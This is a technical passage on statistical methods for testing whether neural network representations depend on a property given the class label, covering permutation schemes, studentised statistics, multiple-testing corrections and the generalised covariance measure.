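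|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ResNet-18 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| ViT large | ViT | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.030 |

Controlling for ResNet-18 reduces the transformer's association with the class names by only a sixth, whereas controlling for the transformer reduces ResNet-18's by almost three quarters. The last row is more surprising, because ResNet-50 has a stronger association than ResNet-152 even though it is smaller and classifies fewer images correctly (79.0 per cent against 82.5). Controlling for ResNet-50 also leaves almost none of ResNet-152's association.

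Higher values mean that the layout of images in a layer more closely resembles the layout of class names in BERT. Zhen and colleagues go too far in interpreting them as more information about the classes, because doubling the activation of one unit changes the distances between images, and with them the distance correlation, without adding or removing any information. The values come without confidence intervals, but the same transformer scores between 0.042 and 0.044 in different comparisons, which suggests that the large differences in the table are not sampling noise. Partial distance correlation can be nonzero even under conditional independence, so the 0.035 does not prove that the transformer contains information about the classes that ResNet-18 lacks.

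### Singular functions of the conditional dependence

HSIC and distance correlation both depend on a kernel or distance that someone has to choose. Xu and Zheng start from the probabilities instead. Their conditional dependence component is the function

$$i(r,l,b) = \frac{P(r,l,b) - P(l)\,P(r\mid l)\,P(b\mid l)}{P(r)\,P(l,b)} = \frac{p_l\,\Delta_l(r,b)}{P(r)\,P(l,b)},$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the gap within class l from the previous section. Its squared size, averaged with weights P(r)P(l, b), is zero if and only if R and B are conditionally independent given L. Gaps from different classes are squared separately and cannot cancel, and for the two coins the squared size is 1. When the dependence is weak, it is approximately twice the conditional mutual information, measured in natural units.

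Like the matrix Q for maximal correlation, this function has a singular value decomposition, $i(r,l,b) = \sum_j \sigma_j f_j(r)\,g_j(l,b)$, and the squared size is the sum of the $\sigma_j^2$. Xu and Zheng learn the leading terms with neural networks. They train them to maximise a score,

$$\mathcal H(f,g) = E[f^\top g] - E[f]^\top E[g] - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(E[ff^\top]\,E[gg^\top]\bigr),$$

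which is highest when f and g reproduce the strongest part of a dependence. One pair of networks, which take R and L as inputs, learns how the representation depends on the label. A second pair, with inputs R and (L, B), learns what the first pair leaves over. For ten classes, the first pair needs at most nine outputs. Even a single pair of outputs from the second stage is enough in principle, because the largest singular value is zero only if all of them are. To serve as a test, the fitted value still needs a reference distribution.

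*Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (Fröhlich, Kostić and colleagues, 2026) proposes SpectralCIT, a conditional independence test that uses the partial covariance operator of R and the pair (B, L) given L. The operator is defined on all functions with finite variance instead of a kernel's family, and it has the same singular values as the component of Xu and Zheng. Because it pairs B with L, R and B are conditionally independent given L if the operator is zero.

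The test trains three networks on 80 per cent of the data: u(R) and v(B, L) with d outputs each, and w(L) with 2d. It rescales the outputs of each network so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. On the remaining n cases it calculates

$$T = n\,\bigl\lVert \hat C_{uv} - \hat C_{uw}\hat C_{wv}\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where each $\hat C$ is a sample covariance matrix, and compares T with a chi-squared distribution with d² degrees of freedom.

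Thin-tailed outputs and a rescaling that becomes exact do not guarantee that this comparison is valid in large samples, contrary to one of their theorems. Suppose R and B are each L plus independent noise, L and the noise are symmetric around zero, u and v return bounded odd functions of R and B, and w returns even functions of L. The outputs can satisfy every condition of the theorem, but w is uncorrelated with u and v, so nothing is subtracted, and T grows with n although R and B are conditionally independent. The test can also reject too often when the variances of u and v change with L. For example, let R and B be independent and normal with mean zero at every L, both with variance 0.2 for half the values of L and 1.8 for the other half. If d = 1 and u and v return R and B, a test at the 5 per cent level rejects about 13 per cent of the time. The test is valid only if w captures what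 u and v share through L and the variances of u and v do not rise and fall together.

A second theorem concerns power. The test detects a dependence with probability at least 1 − δ if the squared norm of the operator exceeds a constant times

$$d\,\mathcal E^2 + \frac{d^2 + d\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the error of the learned approximation, and the d leading singular values account for at least half of the squared norm. More outputs capture more of the dependence but also add noise.

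In simulations with 1,000 cases and a conditioning variable of 50 to 300 dimensions, SpectralCIT controlled its type I error and had high power, while the kernel test and RCIT rejected true null hypotheses too often. SpectralCIT took about half as long as the kernel test. But Fröhlich and colleagues tuned several tests, including their own, by measuring type I error and power on simulated data where the truth was known, which can't be done on a real network.

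The breast cancer application tests whether three gene-expression scores predict survival beyond what a pathology network's 384 image features capture. The scores' partial correlations with survival were −0.006, −0.088 and 0.07. SpectralCIT gave a p-value below 0.001, and the kernel test gave 0.068. However, the 1,341 cases are patches from only 135 microscope slides, with up to ten per slide, and patches from the same slide share a survival outcome. The cases are therefore not independent, so the small p-value is weak evidence.

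A label with k classes has only k − 1 uncorrelated functions with mean zero, so a network w with 2d outputs can meet the rescaling condition only if 2d is at most k − 1. It is simpler to subtract the class means of u and v directly.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What a zero in the population implies | Main assumptions | Cost for n images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC of R and B | Independence, ignoring the label | Characteristic kernels | n² |
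| Conditional operator with R alone | Weak conditional independence | Characteristic kernels | n³, or n² with class means |
| RCoT | Weak conditional independence | Enough random features | Proportional to n |
| KCI test, which pairs R with L | Conditional independence | Characteristic kernels, accurate regression on L | n³ |
| RCIT, which pairs R with L | Conditional independence | Enough random features, accurate regression on L | Proportional to n |
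| Kernel partial correlation | Conditional independence | Characteristic kernel on B, and L does not determine B | n log n with nearest neighbours |
| Partial distance correlation | Neither weak nor full conditional independence | Finite average distances | n² times the number of units |
| Component of Xu and Zheng | Conditional independence | Networks flexible enough to learn the leading term | Training two pairs of networks |
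| SpectralCIT | Conditional independence, if the learned functions include the leading ones | w captures what u and v share through L | Training three networks, then proportional to n |

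## Estimation and false positives when the label is discrete

The measures in the previous sections describe a whole population of images, but an auditor has only a sample. If the auditor searches for the best transformations f and g, the partial correlation in the sample can be large even when the population value is zero.

### How a search inflates the correlation

Subtracting the class means from data on 1,000 images in 10 classes leaves residuals with 990 degrees of freedom. If a layer's 512 units and a variable B are all independent Gaussian noise, then by the formula given earlier for the partial multiple correlation, the units explain on average 512/990, or 52 per cent, of B's residual variance. Their best weighted sum therefore has a sample correlation of about 0.72 with B. The share of variance explained has a standard deviation of only 0.02 between samples, so a second sample of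 the same size would seem to confirm the finding.

Searching over g as well makes the problem worse. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out that when the two sets together have more variables than the sample has cases, some canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the data. If B also had 512 components, the residuals of R and B would each span 512 of the 990 dimensions. The two subspaces would share at least 512 + 512 − 990 = 34 dimensions, so at least 34 canonical correlations would equal 1. Neural networks are more flexible than weighted sums and can overfit even more.

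Shuffling B after fitting f does not correct for the search that produced f. With f held fixed, the correlations between f(R) and shuffled values of B have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.72 would look like overwhelming evidence. The test has to either use images left out of the search or repeat the search on every shuffled dataset.

### Testing on separate images

Suppose we fit f and g on half of the images and test on the other half. In the test half, f and g are fixed functions, so f(R) and g(B) are two numbers per image. In the noise example, their partial correlation now has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.045. The fitting half has only 490 dimensions for 512 units, so an ordinary regression would fit B perfectly. A ridge penalty on the weights of f avoids this. A badly fitted f lowers the power of the test but does not raise its type I error.

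Splitting the images into a fitting half and a testing half reduces the test's power. If we knew the best f and g in advance and their partial correlation was 0.1, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect it 88 per cent of the time with 1,000 images and 60 per cent of the time with 500. We can predict the sign of the correlation from the fitting half, so a one-sided test is valid, and it raises the power with 500 images to 72 per cent. The actual loss is larger because we have to fit f and g on only 500 images.

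The result also depends on which images fall in which half. One can repeat the split and combine the p-values, but they are not independent, because the splits reuse the same images. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) discusses rules that are valid under any dependence. Twice the average of the p-values is a valid p-value. So is K/k times the k-th smallest of K p-values, a result due to Rüger. With 20 splits, one can therefore use twice the tenth smallest p-value. Reporting the smallest p-value would be valid only after multiplying it by 20.

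### Refitting in every shuffle

The alternative uses all the images for both fitting and testing. One shuffles B within the classes, repeats the whole search and records the maximum. After many shuffles, one compares the maximum for the real data with the recorded values. In the noise example, the shuffled searches would also explain about 52 per cent of the variance, so the real result would not be unusual.

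Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, state that a permutation test is valid at any sample size, for any statistic, if the shuffles leave the distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. The statistic can come from training a neural network, but the training has to follow the same procedure on the real and shuffled data. Starting each refit from the weights found on the real data would violate this requirement, as would tuning the learning rate on the real data alone. Steps that use only R and L, such as reducing the layer to its principal components, need not be repeated, because shuffling B does not affect them.

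If one search takes a minute, 999 refits take almost 17 hours. Linear regression is much faster because the part of the calculation that involves the units is the same for every shuffle, so each shuffle needs only a matrix multiplication.

Weak correlations are also hard to detect with refitting. With 512 units and 1,000 images, the true multiple correlation must be about 0.34 for an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent level. For a single feature chosen in advance, a correlation of 0.09 is enough. It is therefore often worth reducing a large layer to a few dozen components before the search, although this may discard the direction the search is meant to find.

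### Learning features for power

In the fitting half, f and g can be chosen to maximise their correlation, which is the obvious objective, or an estimate of the test's power. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026) take the second approach in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*. For HSIC, they maximise the statistic divided by its standard deviation, because that ratio largely determines the power in large samples. They train deep networks to extract features from both variables on one part of the data, and run a permutation test on the rest.

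In one of their problems, the two variables have up to 50 dimensions in total, and only two of these depend on each other. A standard Gaussian kernel detected the dependence easily with four dimensions but not with ten, whereas the learned features needed far fewer samples. But when Xu and colleagues gave every method the same total number of cases, tests with ready-made kernels, which need no fitting data, beat some of the learned tests on small datasets and lost to them on large ones.

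For statistics derived from mutual information, features that maximised the estimate of mutual information gave more powerful permutation tests than features that maximised the formula for power. The formula assumes a fixed threshold, while a permutation test calculates its threshold from the sample.

These experiments test ordinary independence, and Xu and colleagues leave conditional independence to future work. The method extends easily to conditioning on a class label if the features are centred within each class during fitting and shuffled only within classes during testing. With a continuous covariate, optimising the test for power is riskier. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* found that choosing the kernel on the conditioning variable for power could also increase false positives, because the more sensitive test also detects errors in the adjustment.

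*Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) improves its kernel as data arrive. In a high-dimensional benchmark, its test had high power and few false positives, while two competing sequential tests rejected true null hypotheses far too often.

Duong, Hoang and Nguyen (2025), in *Amortized Conditional Independence Testing*, train a transformer on simulated data to recognise conditional dependence from a whole dataset at once. They calculate p-values by comparing its output on the dataset being tested with its outputs on simulated datasets in which conditional independence holds. The type I error on real activations therefore depends on how closely the activations resemble the simulations. When the conditioning variable is a class label, one could avoid this by using the transformer's output as the statistic in a within-class permutation test.

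### Shuffling all residuals or shuffling within classes

For fixed f and g, let R and B be the two transformed variables, and let $e_R$ and $e_B$ be their residuals after subtracting the class means. A common shortcut is to shuffle $e_B$ across the whole sample, as Reimers and colleagues did in their tests of skin lesion classifiers. This can cause problems because classes can also differ in the spread of R and B, and subtracting the means does not remove that difference.

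Take again the two equally common classes in which R and B are independent and normal, both with standard deviation 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. The numerator of the partial correlation, scaled by the sample size, is

$$T = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i e_{R,i}\,e_{B,i}.$$

In a large sample, T has mean zero and variance $E[e_R^2 e_B^2]$. Within a class, this expectation is the product of the two residual variances, which is 1 × 1 in the first class and 9 × 9 in the second, so the variance of T is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. A global shuffle pairs each residual of R with a residual of B from a random image, so the variance of T becomes the product of the overall variances. Each of these is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the product is 25.

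The real statistic thus has a standard deviation of √41, or about 6.4, while the global shuffle gives 5. A two-sided test at the 1 per cent level rejects when |T| exceeds 2.576 × 5 = 12.9. That threshold is only 2.01 true standard deviations, so the test rejects about 4.4 per cent of the time. More data do not lower this rate, because both variances stay the same as the sample grows.

The direction of the error depends on whether R and B have their large spread in the same class.

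| Standard deviations of R | Standard deviations of B | True variance of T | Variance after a global shuffle | Type I error at a nominal 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 41 | 25 | 4.4 per cent |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 per cent |
| 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 9 | 25 | 0.002 per cent |

In the last row the test almost never rejects a true null hypothesis, but it also misses dependence that a calibrated test would find.

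Unequal class sizes can make the inflation larger. In the chest radiographs described earlier, the collapsed-lung group is much smaller than the other group and has far more tubes. If a unit's standard deviation were three times as large in that group, a global shuffle at the 1 per cent level would reject about 15 per cent of the time.

*Randomization Inference* (2024) gives the general rule for a correlation. If two variables are uncorrelated, n times the variance of the sample correlation approaches $E[e_R^2e_B^2]/(E[e_R^2]\,E[e_B^2])$, whereas shuffling always gives about 1. The ratio is 41/25 in the first row of the table. In principle it can be anything from zero to infinity, so the type I error can be close to 1.

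Shuffling the values of B within each class avoids the problem. With the labels and representations held fixed, conditional independence means that the values of B in a class are independent draws from a single distribution, which doesn't depend on the representations. If a class has m images, all m! ways of assigning its values of B to its images are therefore equally likely. The real assignment is one of them, so the ranking argument given earlier for ordinary permutation tests applies. It holds for any statistic and doesn't assume a normal distribution, equal variances or a large sample.

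*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) defines the p-value as the share of all such assignments whose statistic is at least as large as the statistic on the real data. With three dogs and two cats there are 3! × 2! = 12 assignments. Larger datasets have too many to list, so one draws M random shuffles and uses the first section's formula with the added 1.

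For T, one can even calculate the variance of the within-class shuffles by hand. If $S_{R,l}$ and $S_{B,l}$ are the sums of squared residuals in class l, which has $m_l$ images, the variance is

$$\frac1n\sum_l \frac{S_{R,l}\,S_{B,l}}{m_l-1}.$$

In the example, this expression approaches 41, as expected. Dividing T by its square root gives a quick normal test, which is useful for screening thousands of units when the classes are not too small.

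The shuffle controls the type I error rate, but the power depends on the statistic. One statistic that Chen and colleagues suggest, the average of the absolute covariances within groups, can detect a correlation of +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in another, which the partial correlation misses. With a suitable kernel and enough data, HSIC computed within each class detects any fixed dependence.

### Dividing by the standard deviation of the products

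There is also a way to repair the normal approximation and the global shuffle. Instead of assuming that the variance of the products $e_R e_B$ equals the product of the variances, one estimates it directly:

$$Z = \frac{T}{\sqrt{\hat V}}, \qquad \hat V = \text{sample variance of the products } e_{R,i}\,e_{B,i}.$$

In the example, $\hat V$ approaches 41 for the real data, so Z is approximately standard normal and the test rejects at the stated rate. After a global shuffle, $\hat V$ approaches 25, which is also the variance of T, so the shuffled Z is approximately standard normal too. Statisticians call this step studentising. The generalised covariance measure, which the next section uses for continuous covariates, is based on the same ratio.

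Ai and Niu prove that studentising makes the global shuffle valid in large samples under conditional independence, provided the adjustment for L is accurate enough and is repeated after every shuffle. When L is a class label, repeating the adjustment means recalculating the class means of the shuffled variable. The test is exact at any sample size if the shuffled variable is independent of the other variable and the label together.

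In one example of the effect, the covariate has two values, and the outcome is a count whose variance is five times its mean for one value and equal to its mean for the other. With 500 cases and a 1 per cent level, the permutation test controlled type I error when it estimated the variance from the products, but not when it took the variance from a Poisson model.

Within-class shuffling needs no such repair under conditional independence, but studentising matters for any claim beyond R and B being dependent. In the earlier unit with R = B², where B is standard normal within each class, the partial correlation is zero. The products have variance 10, but a within-class shuffle gives 2, so a test of the plain partial correlation at the 1 per cent level rejects about 25 per cent of the time. The test is right to reject conditional independence, but it would be wrong to conclude that activation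 rises, or falls, with brightness. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) warns of the same mistake when comparing two groups. Unequal spread can cause the rejection, and the sign of the sample difference can then mislead. Using a studentised statistic with within-class shuffling keeps the test exact under conditional independence and makes claims about the sign reliable in large samples.

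### Dependent residuals under conditional independence

The unequal-variance example causes a more serious problem for tests that detect nonlinear dependence. Its pooled residuals are dependent because large residuals of both variables tend to come from the class with the wide spread. The residual of B is larger than 3 in absolute value for 16 per cent of all images, but for 31 per cent of the images where the residual of R is also larger than 3 in absolute value.

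Applying HSIC to the pooled residuals and shuffling them globally tests whether $e_R$ and $e_B$ are independent. Here they are dependent even though R and B are conditionally independent, so with a Gaussian kernel the probability of rejection approaches 1 as the sample grows. The partial correlation's type I error stayed at 4.4 per cent because the pooled residuals were uncorrelated. A very wide kernel makes HSIC behave almost like a squared covariance, so the problem appears only in larger samples, but the mismatch between 41 and 25 remains.

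Duong and colleagues state that one can replace conditional independence with independence of the residuals when the residuals of R and B are jointly independent of L. Subtracting the class means only makes the residuals uncorrelated with L, which is a weaker condition. In this example, also dividing each residual by its class's standard deviation would be enough, because both residuals would then be standard normal in both classes. It would not be enough for a yes-or-no property like the chest tube, whose distribution has a different shape in each class even after rescaling.

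Shuffling within classes solves the problem for any distribution. The pooled HSIC is still larger than zero under conditional independence, but it is equally large in the shuffled datasets. One can also calculate HSIC in each class and add the results, which removes the irrelevant dependence from the statistic. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) offers a faster test for large classes. The test splits the data and studentises a version of HSIC, so one can compare the result with a normal distribution instead of running hundreds of shuffles.

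### Small classes and rare properties

A class with one image cannot be shuffled, and a class with two images has only two possible assignments, so K classes of two have $2^K$ assignments. Swapping every pair reverses the sign of T but not its size, so the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^K$. The test therefore needs at least eight pairs to reach the 1 per cent level.

Many small classes can still be informative together. For the partial correlation, 1,000 images in 500 pairs have about the power of 500 images in a few large classes, because the pairs leave 500 degrees of freedom. Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for pairing neighbouring values of a continuous covariate. If the distribution of the other two variables changes smoothly with the covariate, pairing reduces power by at most a constant factor compared with the best possible test.

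Studentising does not fix the normal approximation in small classes, because $\hat V$ ignores the degrees of freedom used to estimate the class means. For Gaussian data in classes of m images, $\hat V$ underestimates the variance of T by a factor of m/(m − 1). A test at a nominal 1 per cent level therefore rejects about 7 per cent of the time with classes of two and 1.5 per cent with classes of ten. Shuffling the residuals globally without recalculating the class means causes a similar error. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, found it in brain imaging studies, where researchers often regress out other variables and then shuffle the residuals as if they were independent. Shuffling within classes avoids this error because it leaves the class means unchanged, so shuffling the residuals is the same as shuffling the original values.

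Rare properties cause similar difficulties in large classes. If only one of 50 images in a class shows a tube, shuffling can only move the tube to one of 50 places. The statistic then has a skewed distribution with few possible values, which the normal curve approximates poorly. Ai and Niu found that permutation helped most in such sparse data. Their studentised test stayed close to its nominal level, while two tests based on random sign changes rejected more than twice as often as they should have.

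Merging small classes allows more possible shuffles, but the test is no longer exact because images from different original classes are not interchangeable. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim and colleagues, 2021), which has the same main title as the later paper by Chen and colleagues, describes this trade-off for continuous covariates, where narrow groups are needed to control false positives but wide groups can be needed for power. If classes must be merged, the best ones to merge are those in which R and B have similar distributions in separate data.

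How the sample is split also affects how many pairs the test can use. If each image is assigned to a half at random, only about 125 of 500 pairs end up complete in the test half, whereas assigning whole pairs leaves 250.

### Several images of one subject

Medical datasets often contain many images of the same patient. These images share the patient's age and sex and tend to produce similar network activations. Shuffling age separately for each image destroys this structure, so the shuffled data look more regular than the real data.

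Suppose every patient has m images with the same label. Let $c_R$ be the correlation between the residuals of R for two images of the same patient, and $c_B$ the corresponding value for B. If R and B are conditionally independent, the true variance of T is

$$1 + (m-1)\,c_R\,c_B$$

times the variance that comes from shuffling single images. For age, $c_B$ is 1. With ten images per patient and $c_R = 0.5$, the factor is 5.5, and a test at the 1 per cent level rejects about 27 per cent of the time. Collecting more images of the same patients would make this worse.

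The simplest remedy is to average f(R) over each patient's images and keep one row per patient. One can also keep all the images and permute ages among patients with the same label and the same number of images, so that all of a patient's images receive the same new age. If some patients have images in several classes, ages must be exchanged only between patients with the same number of images in each class. For a property that varies between images of one patient, such as the presence of a ruler next to a lesion, one can exchange whole sequences of values between patients.

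Such properties can also be shuffled within each patient, but this tests a narrower question because it holds both the patient and the label fixed. It can't be used to test for age, because the shuffle would leave every age unchanged.

The split between fitting and testing must also keep all of a patient's images in the same half. Otherwise f can learn to identify individual patients and output their ages from the fitting data. It would then predict age in the test half even if nothing in the representation indicated the age of a new patient.

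Images may also cluster by hospital or camera. If there are only a few groups, exchanging whole groups leaves too few assignments for a useful test. *Randomization Inference* describes approximate tests for a small, fixed number of groups, such as villages or schools. These tests rely on having many observations in each group.

### Many tests at once

Testing each of 512 units at the 1 per cent level produces about five false positives on average if none of them depends on B. The Bonferroni method divides the level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive below the chosen level. With 512 units and a chosen level of 5 per cent, a unit's p-value must be at most about 0.0001 to be significant. The smallest possible p-value with M shuffles is 1/(M + 1), so this requires at least 10,239 shuffles.

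Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and has the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with α/512, the next with α/511, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method instead limits the expected share of false positives among all rejections, and is valid under any dependence between the tests. It suits a screening study in which a few false positives are acceptable.

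These methods use only the individual p-values and are usually stricter than necessary when the units are correlated. Permutation works better. Each shuffle moves the values of B between images of the same class but keeps each image's list of activations intact. One then calculates the partial correlation for all 512 units and records the largest absolute value. A unit is significant at the 5 per cent level if its absolute partial correlation in the unshuffled data exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima. With 1,000 images in 10 classes, the Bonferroni threshold is a correlation of about 0.12. If the 512 units were copies of 20 independent ones, the permutation threshold would be about 0.10.

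The guarantee is exact if the units that are individually independent of B are also jointly independent of it. *Randomization Inference* shows that, in a similar problem, studentised statistics still give approximately the right error rate in large samples when this condition fails.

Comparing the first canonical correlation with its values on shuffled data is enough to test whether a layer depends on B at all. Winkler and colleagues show that the same comparison produces too many false positives for the second and later canonical correlations, because the shuffled data still contain the variation that the first pair has already explained. They remove this variation step by step and stop at the first canonical correlation that is not significant.

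The number of tests includes every layer, property, training checkpoint and statistic that the researcher tried, even if only one appears in the final report.

### Majority votes among tests

Different statistics can give different results. To reduce false positives, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, run three tests at the 1 per cent level and accept the result that at least two of them share. The tests are a conditional version of HSIC with shuffling within labels, RCoT, and a nearest-neighbour estimate of conditional mutual information.

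Without further assumptions, a majority vote of the three tests can slightly increase the false positive rate. If each test wrongly rejects with probability α, the expected number of wrong rejections is 3α. A wrong majority requires at least two of them, so its probability is at most 3α/2, or 1.5 per cent when α is 1 per cent. The vote reaches this bound if each of the three pairs of tests errs together on 0.5 per cent of datasets and no test errs alone. With three independent tests, the vote would err only 0.03 per cent of the time, and with three identical tests 1 per cent. Tests on the same images probably fall between these two cases.

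A majority vote does not correct an error that the tests share. If all three tests treat images of the same patient as independent and err together 27 per cent of the time, the majority vote is wrong just as often. Voting can also reduce power, because it will usually miss a dependence that only one of the three tests can detect, however strong the evidence from that test.

Rüger's rule turns the vote into a test with a guaranteed level. It multiplies the second smallest of the three p-values by 3/2, which means requiring two p-values of at most 0.0067 for an overall level of 1 per cent. *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (2026) describes this voting interpretation and notes that no smaller factor works in general. If the three tests are sensitive to different kinds of dependence, three times the smallest p-value is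 a better choice because one strong result is enough. For p-values of 0.002, 0.04 and 0.3, Rüger's rule gives 0.06 and three times the smallest gives 0.006. One has to choose the rule before seeing the results.

Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, requires independent tests. It can combine separate tests in different classes, but not several tests on the same images. Even with independent tests, it can magnify small errors in the p-values. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) reports that Fisher's method gave too many false positives when it combined p-values from a poorly calibrated kernel test. Tippett's method, which uses the smallest p-value, worked better.

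### A step-by-step procedure

1. Decide on the label, the tested variables, the layers, the statistic and the significance level before looking at any results. Use images on which the network was not trained.
2. Count the images and subjects in each class, and check how much R and B vary there. A class in which either is constant contributes no evidence. If no class remains, report that the data cannot answer the question.
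3. If subjects have several images, average f(R) for each subject or define blocks of images that can move together.
4. If f and g need fitting, divide the subjects into two parts within each class. Fit on the first part, subtracting the class means after applying f and g, and use only the second part from here on. Alternatively, keep all the data and repeat the entire fit in step 6.
5. Calculate the chosen statistic. The studentised partial correlation suits a question about the direction of a linear relation between f(R) and g(B). HSIC in each class, summed over classes, suits a question about any dependence.
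6. Shuffle B within classes, moving subjects or blocks where necessary, and recalculate the statistic. Do this 9,999 times, or more often if there are many tests.
7. Calculate the p-value, counting the real data as one of the shuffles.
8. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests. For many units in one layer, use the largest statistic from each shuffle.
9. Report the partial correlation with a confidence interval, and the correlation within each class. Near zero, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat V/n}$ divided by the standard deviations of both residuals, provided that the classes are not small. In the unequal-variance example with 1,000 images, the 95 per cent interval extends 0.08 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.06 from Fisher's formula.
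10. Check the whole procedure on data for which the null hypothesis is true. Shuffle B within classes once, treat the result as if it were the real dataset, and run every step, including the fitting. Over several hundred repetitions, a test at the 1 per cent level should reject about 1 per cent of the time. A clearly higher rate points to a mistake in the code or to a step that used the real values of B.

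## Conditioning on continuous covariates

Subtracting class means works because each class contains enough images to estimate its means directly. When L is a patient's exact age, the length of a text or another model's score, most values occur only once. One then has to estimate the mean of R at a given L from cases with similar values of L, and any error in this estimate stays in the residuals.

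The earlier example with squares shows how large the error can be. L is standard normal, and R and B each equal L² plus independent noise, here with variance 1. R and B are independent given L, but linear regression on L leaves a partial correlation of 2/3. With 200 cases, Fisher's z test would wrongly reject conditional independence almost every time.

### No test is valid for every distribution

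Shah and Peters proved that no test of conditional independence works in general when the conditioning variable L is continuous. Suppose a test rejects with probability at most α under every joint distribution of R, B and L that has a density and satisfies $R \perp\!\!\!\perp B \mid L$. Then it also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution with a density in which R and B are conditionally dependent. The test is therefore no more powerful than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. The theorem holds at every sample size and for bounded variables, and R and B may be discrete as long as L is continuous.

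The proof hides R in the late digits of L. Suppose a test rejects with probability above α under some conditionally dependent distribution. If a patient is aged 52.31 years and has an activation of 0.847, the proof changes the age to 52.310847. The new age determines the activation to three decimals, so given that age, the rounded activation adds no information about B. Adding a little noise gives the new variables a density while leaving the hidden digits readable. The new data are conditionally independent, but by keeping more digits we can make them as close to the original data as we like. The test then rejects with almost the same probability on both, so it also rejects the conditionally independent distribution with probability above α and is not valid. Tests with very irregular rejection rules need an extra step, in which Shah and Peters consider many ways of hiding the digits and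 show that at least one works.

However, dependent and independent distributions are not always close to each other. Shah and Peters give a dependent distribution that differs from every conditionally independent one with the same bounds on the variables by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event. A test that examined the right digits could detect the dependence in any one distribution of this kind, but another distribution encodes the information in later digits.

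*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* gives a simple example in which D is the thirtieth decimal digit of L, and R and B each equal D plus independent standard normal noise. R and B have a correlation of 0.89, and L explains all of it, but no ordinary regression on L would detect this.

The theorem does not apply to a class label, because a label has no extra digits in which information could be hidden. Each value also recurs, so we can compare R and B among cases with exactly the same label. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that if L takes finitely or countably many values, some test keeps its level at every sample size and makes only finitely many mistakes as data accumulate. This result covers ages in whole years and text lengths in tokens. In practice, it helps only if values repeat often enough. If 1,000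 texts have 900 different lengths, there are few texts of equal length to compare.

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. For each conditionally independent distribution, their type I error approaches α as the sample grows, but the sample size this takes may differ from one distribution to another. Sutherland shows that even a test with this weaker guarantee can't detect every dependence, because for any small ε, there is a dependent distribution under which its power stays at or below α + ε in the long run. The weaker guarantee does make some power possible, however. Sutherland constructs a test with this guarantee whose power exceeds α for every dependent distribution in large samples, and approaches 1 when the dependence is larger than a threshold chosen in advance.

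Stronger guarantees require assumptions, and *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) lists two common ones: a known or well-estimated distribution of one variable given L, and a distribution that changes smoothly with L. An auditor who generates artificial images and draws B at random given L knows the distribution of B given L exactly, and can draw new values of B from it to get a valid reference for any statistic. For photographs or medical records, the auditor usually has to rely on smoothness.

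### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test whose validity depends mainly on how well one can predict R and B from L. One chooses any regression method, such as boosted trees or a neural network, and obtains predictions $\hat\mu_R(L)$ and $\hat\mu_B(L)$. For each case, one multiplies the two residuals,

$$q_i = \bigl(R_i-\hat\mu_R(L_i)\bigr)\bigl(B_i-\hat\mu_B(L_i)\bigr),$$

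and divides the mean product by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar q}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i q_i^2-\bar q^2}}.$$

Z is the studentised partial correlation from the last section, with regression predictions in place of class means. If the regressions are accurate enough, Z is approximately standard normal under conditional independence.

To see what "accurate enough" means, write each residual as true noise plus the error of the regression. The product then has four parts. Noise times noise averages to zero and gives the normal distribution. The two products of noise and regression error also average to zero, and they become negligible as the regressions improve. The product of the two regression errors need not average to zero. If $A_R$ and $A_B$ are the mean squared errors of the estimated means, the main condition is

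$$n\,A_R\,A_B \to 0.$$

It is enough for each error to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A more accurate regression can also compensate for a less accurate one, and if either is exact, the product of the errors is zero.

With noise of variance 1, the regression errors shift Z by at most about $\sqrt{n A_R A_B}$. If there are 1,000 cases and both regressions are typically wrong by 0.1, so that $A_R = A_B = 0.01$, the shift is at most 0.32, and a test at the 5 per cent level has a type I error rate of at most about 6 per cent. If both regressions make the same error, typically 0.25 in size, the test wrongly rejects almost half the time. Collecting more cases raises this error rate unless the regressions also improve.

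In the example with squares, fitting a straight line gives $A_R = A_B = 2$, the variance of L², at any sample size. The test therefore fails, as partial correlation does. A quadratic regression has errors of about 3/n, so with 200 cases the shift is at most about 0.2.

The condition is easy to meet for a single covariate if the means have bounded slopes, but it becomes harder with more covariates. Without further structure, at least one of the two means must have smoothness of at least d/2 for d covariates, or roughly five derivatives for ten covariates. If the means are linear and depend on only a few covariates, a regression that selects those few can still be accurate enough.

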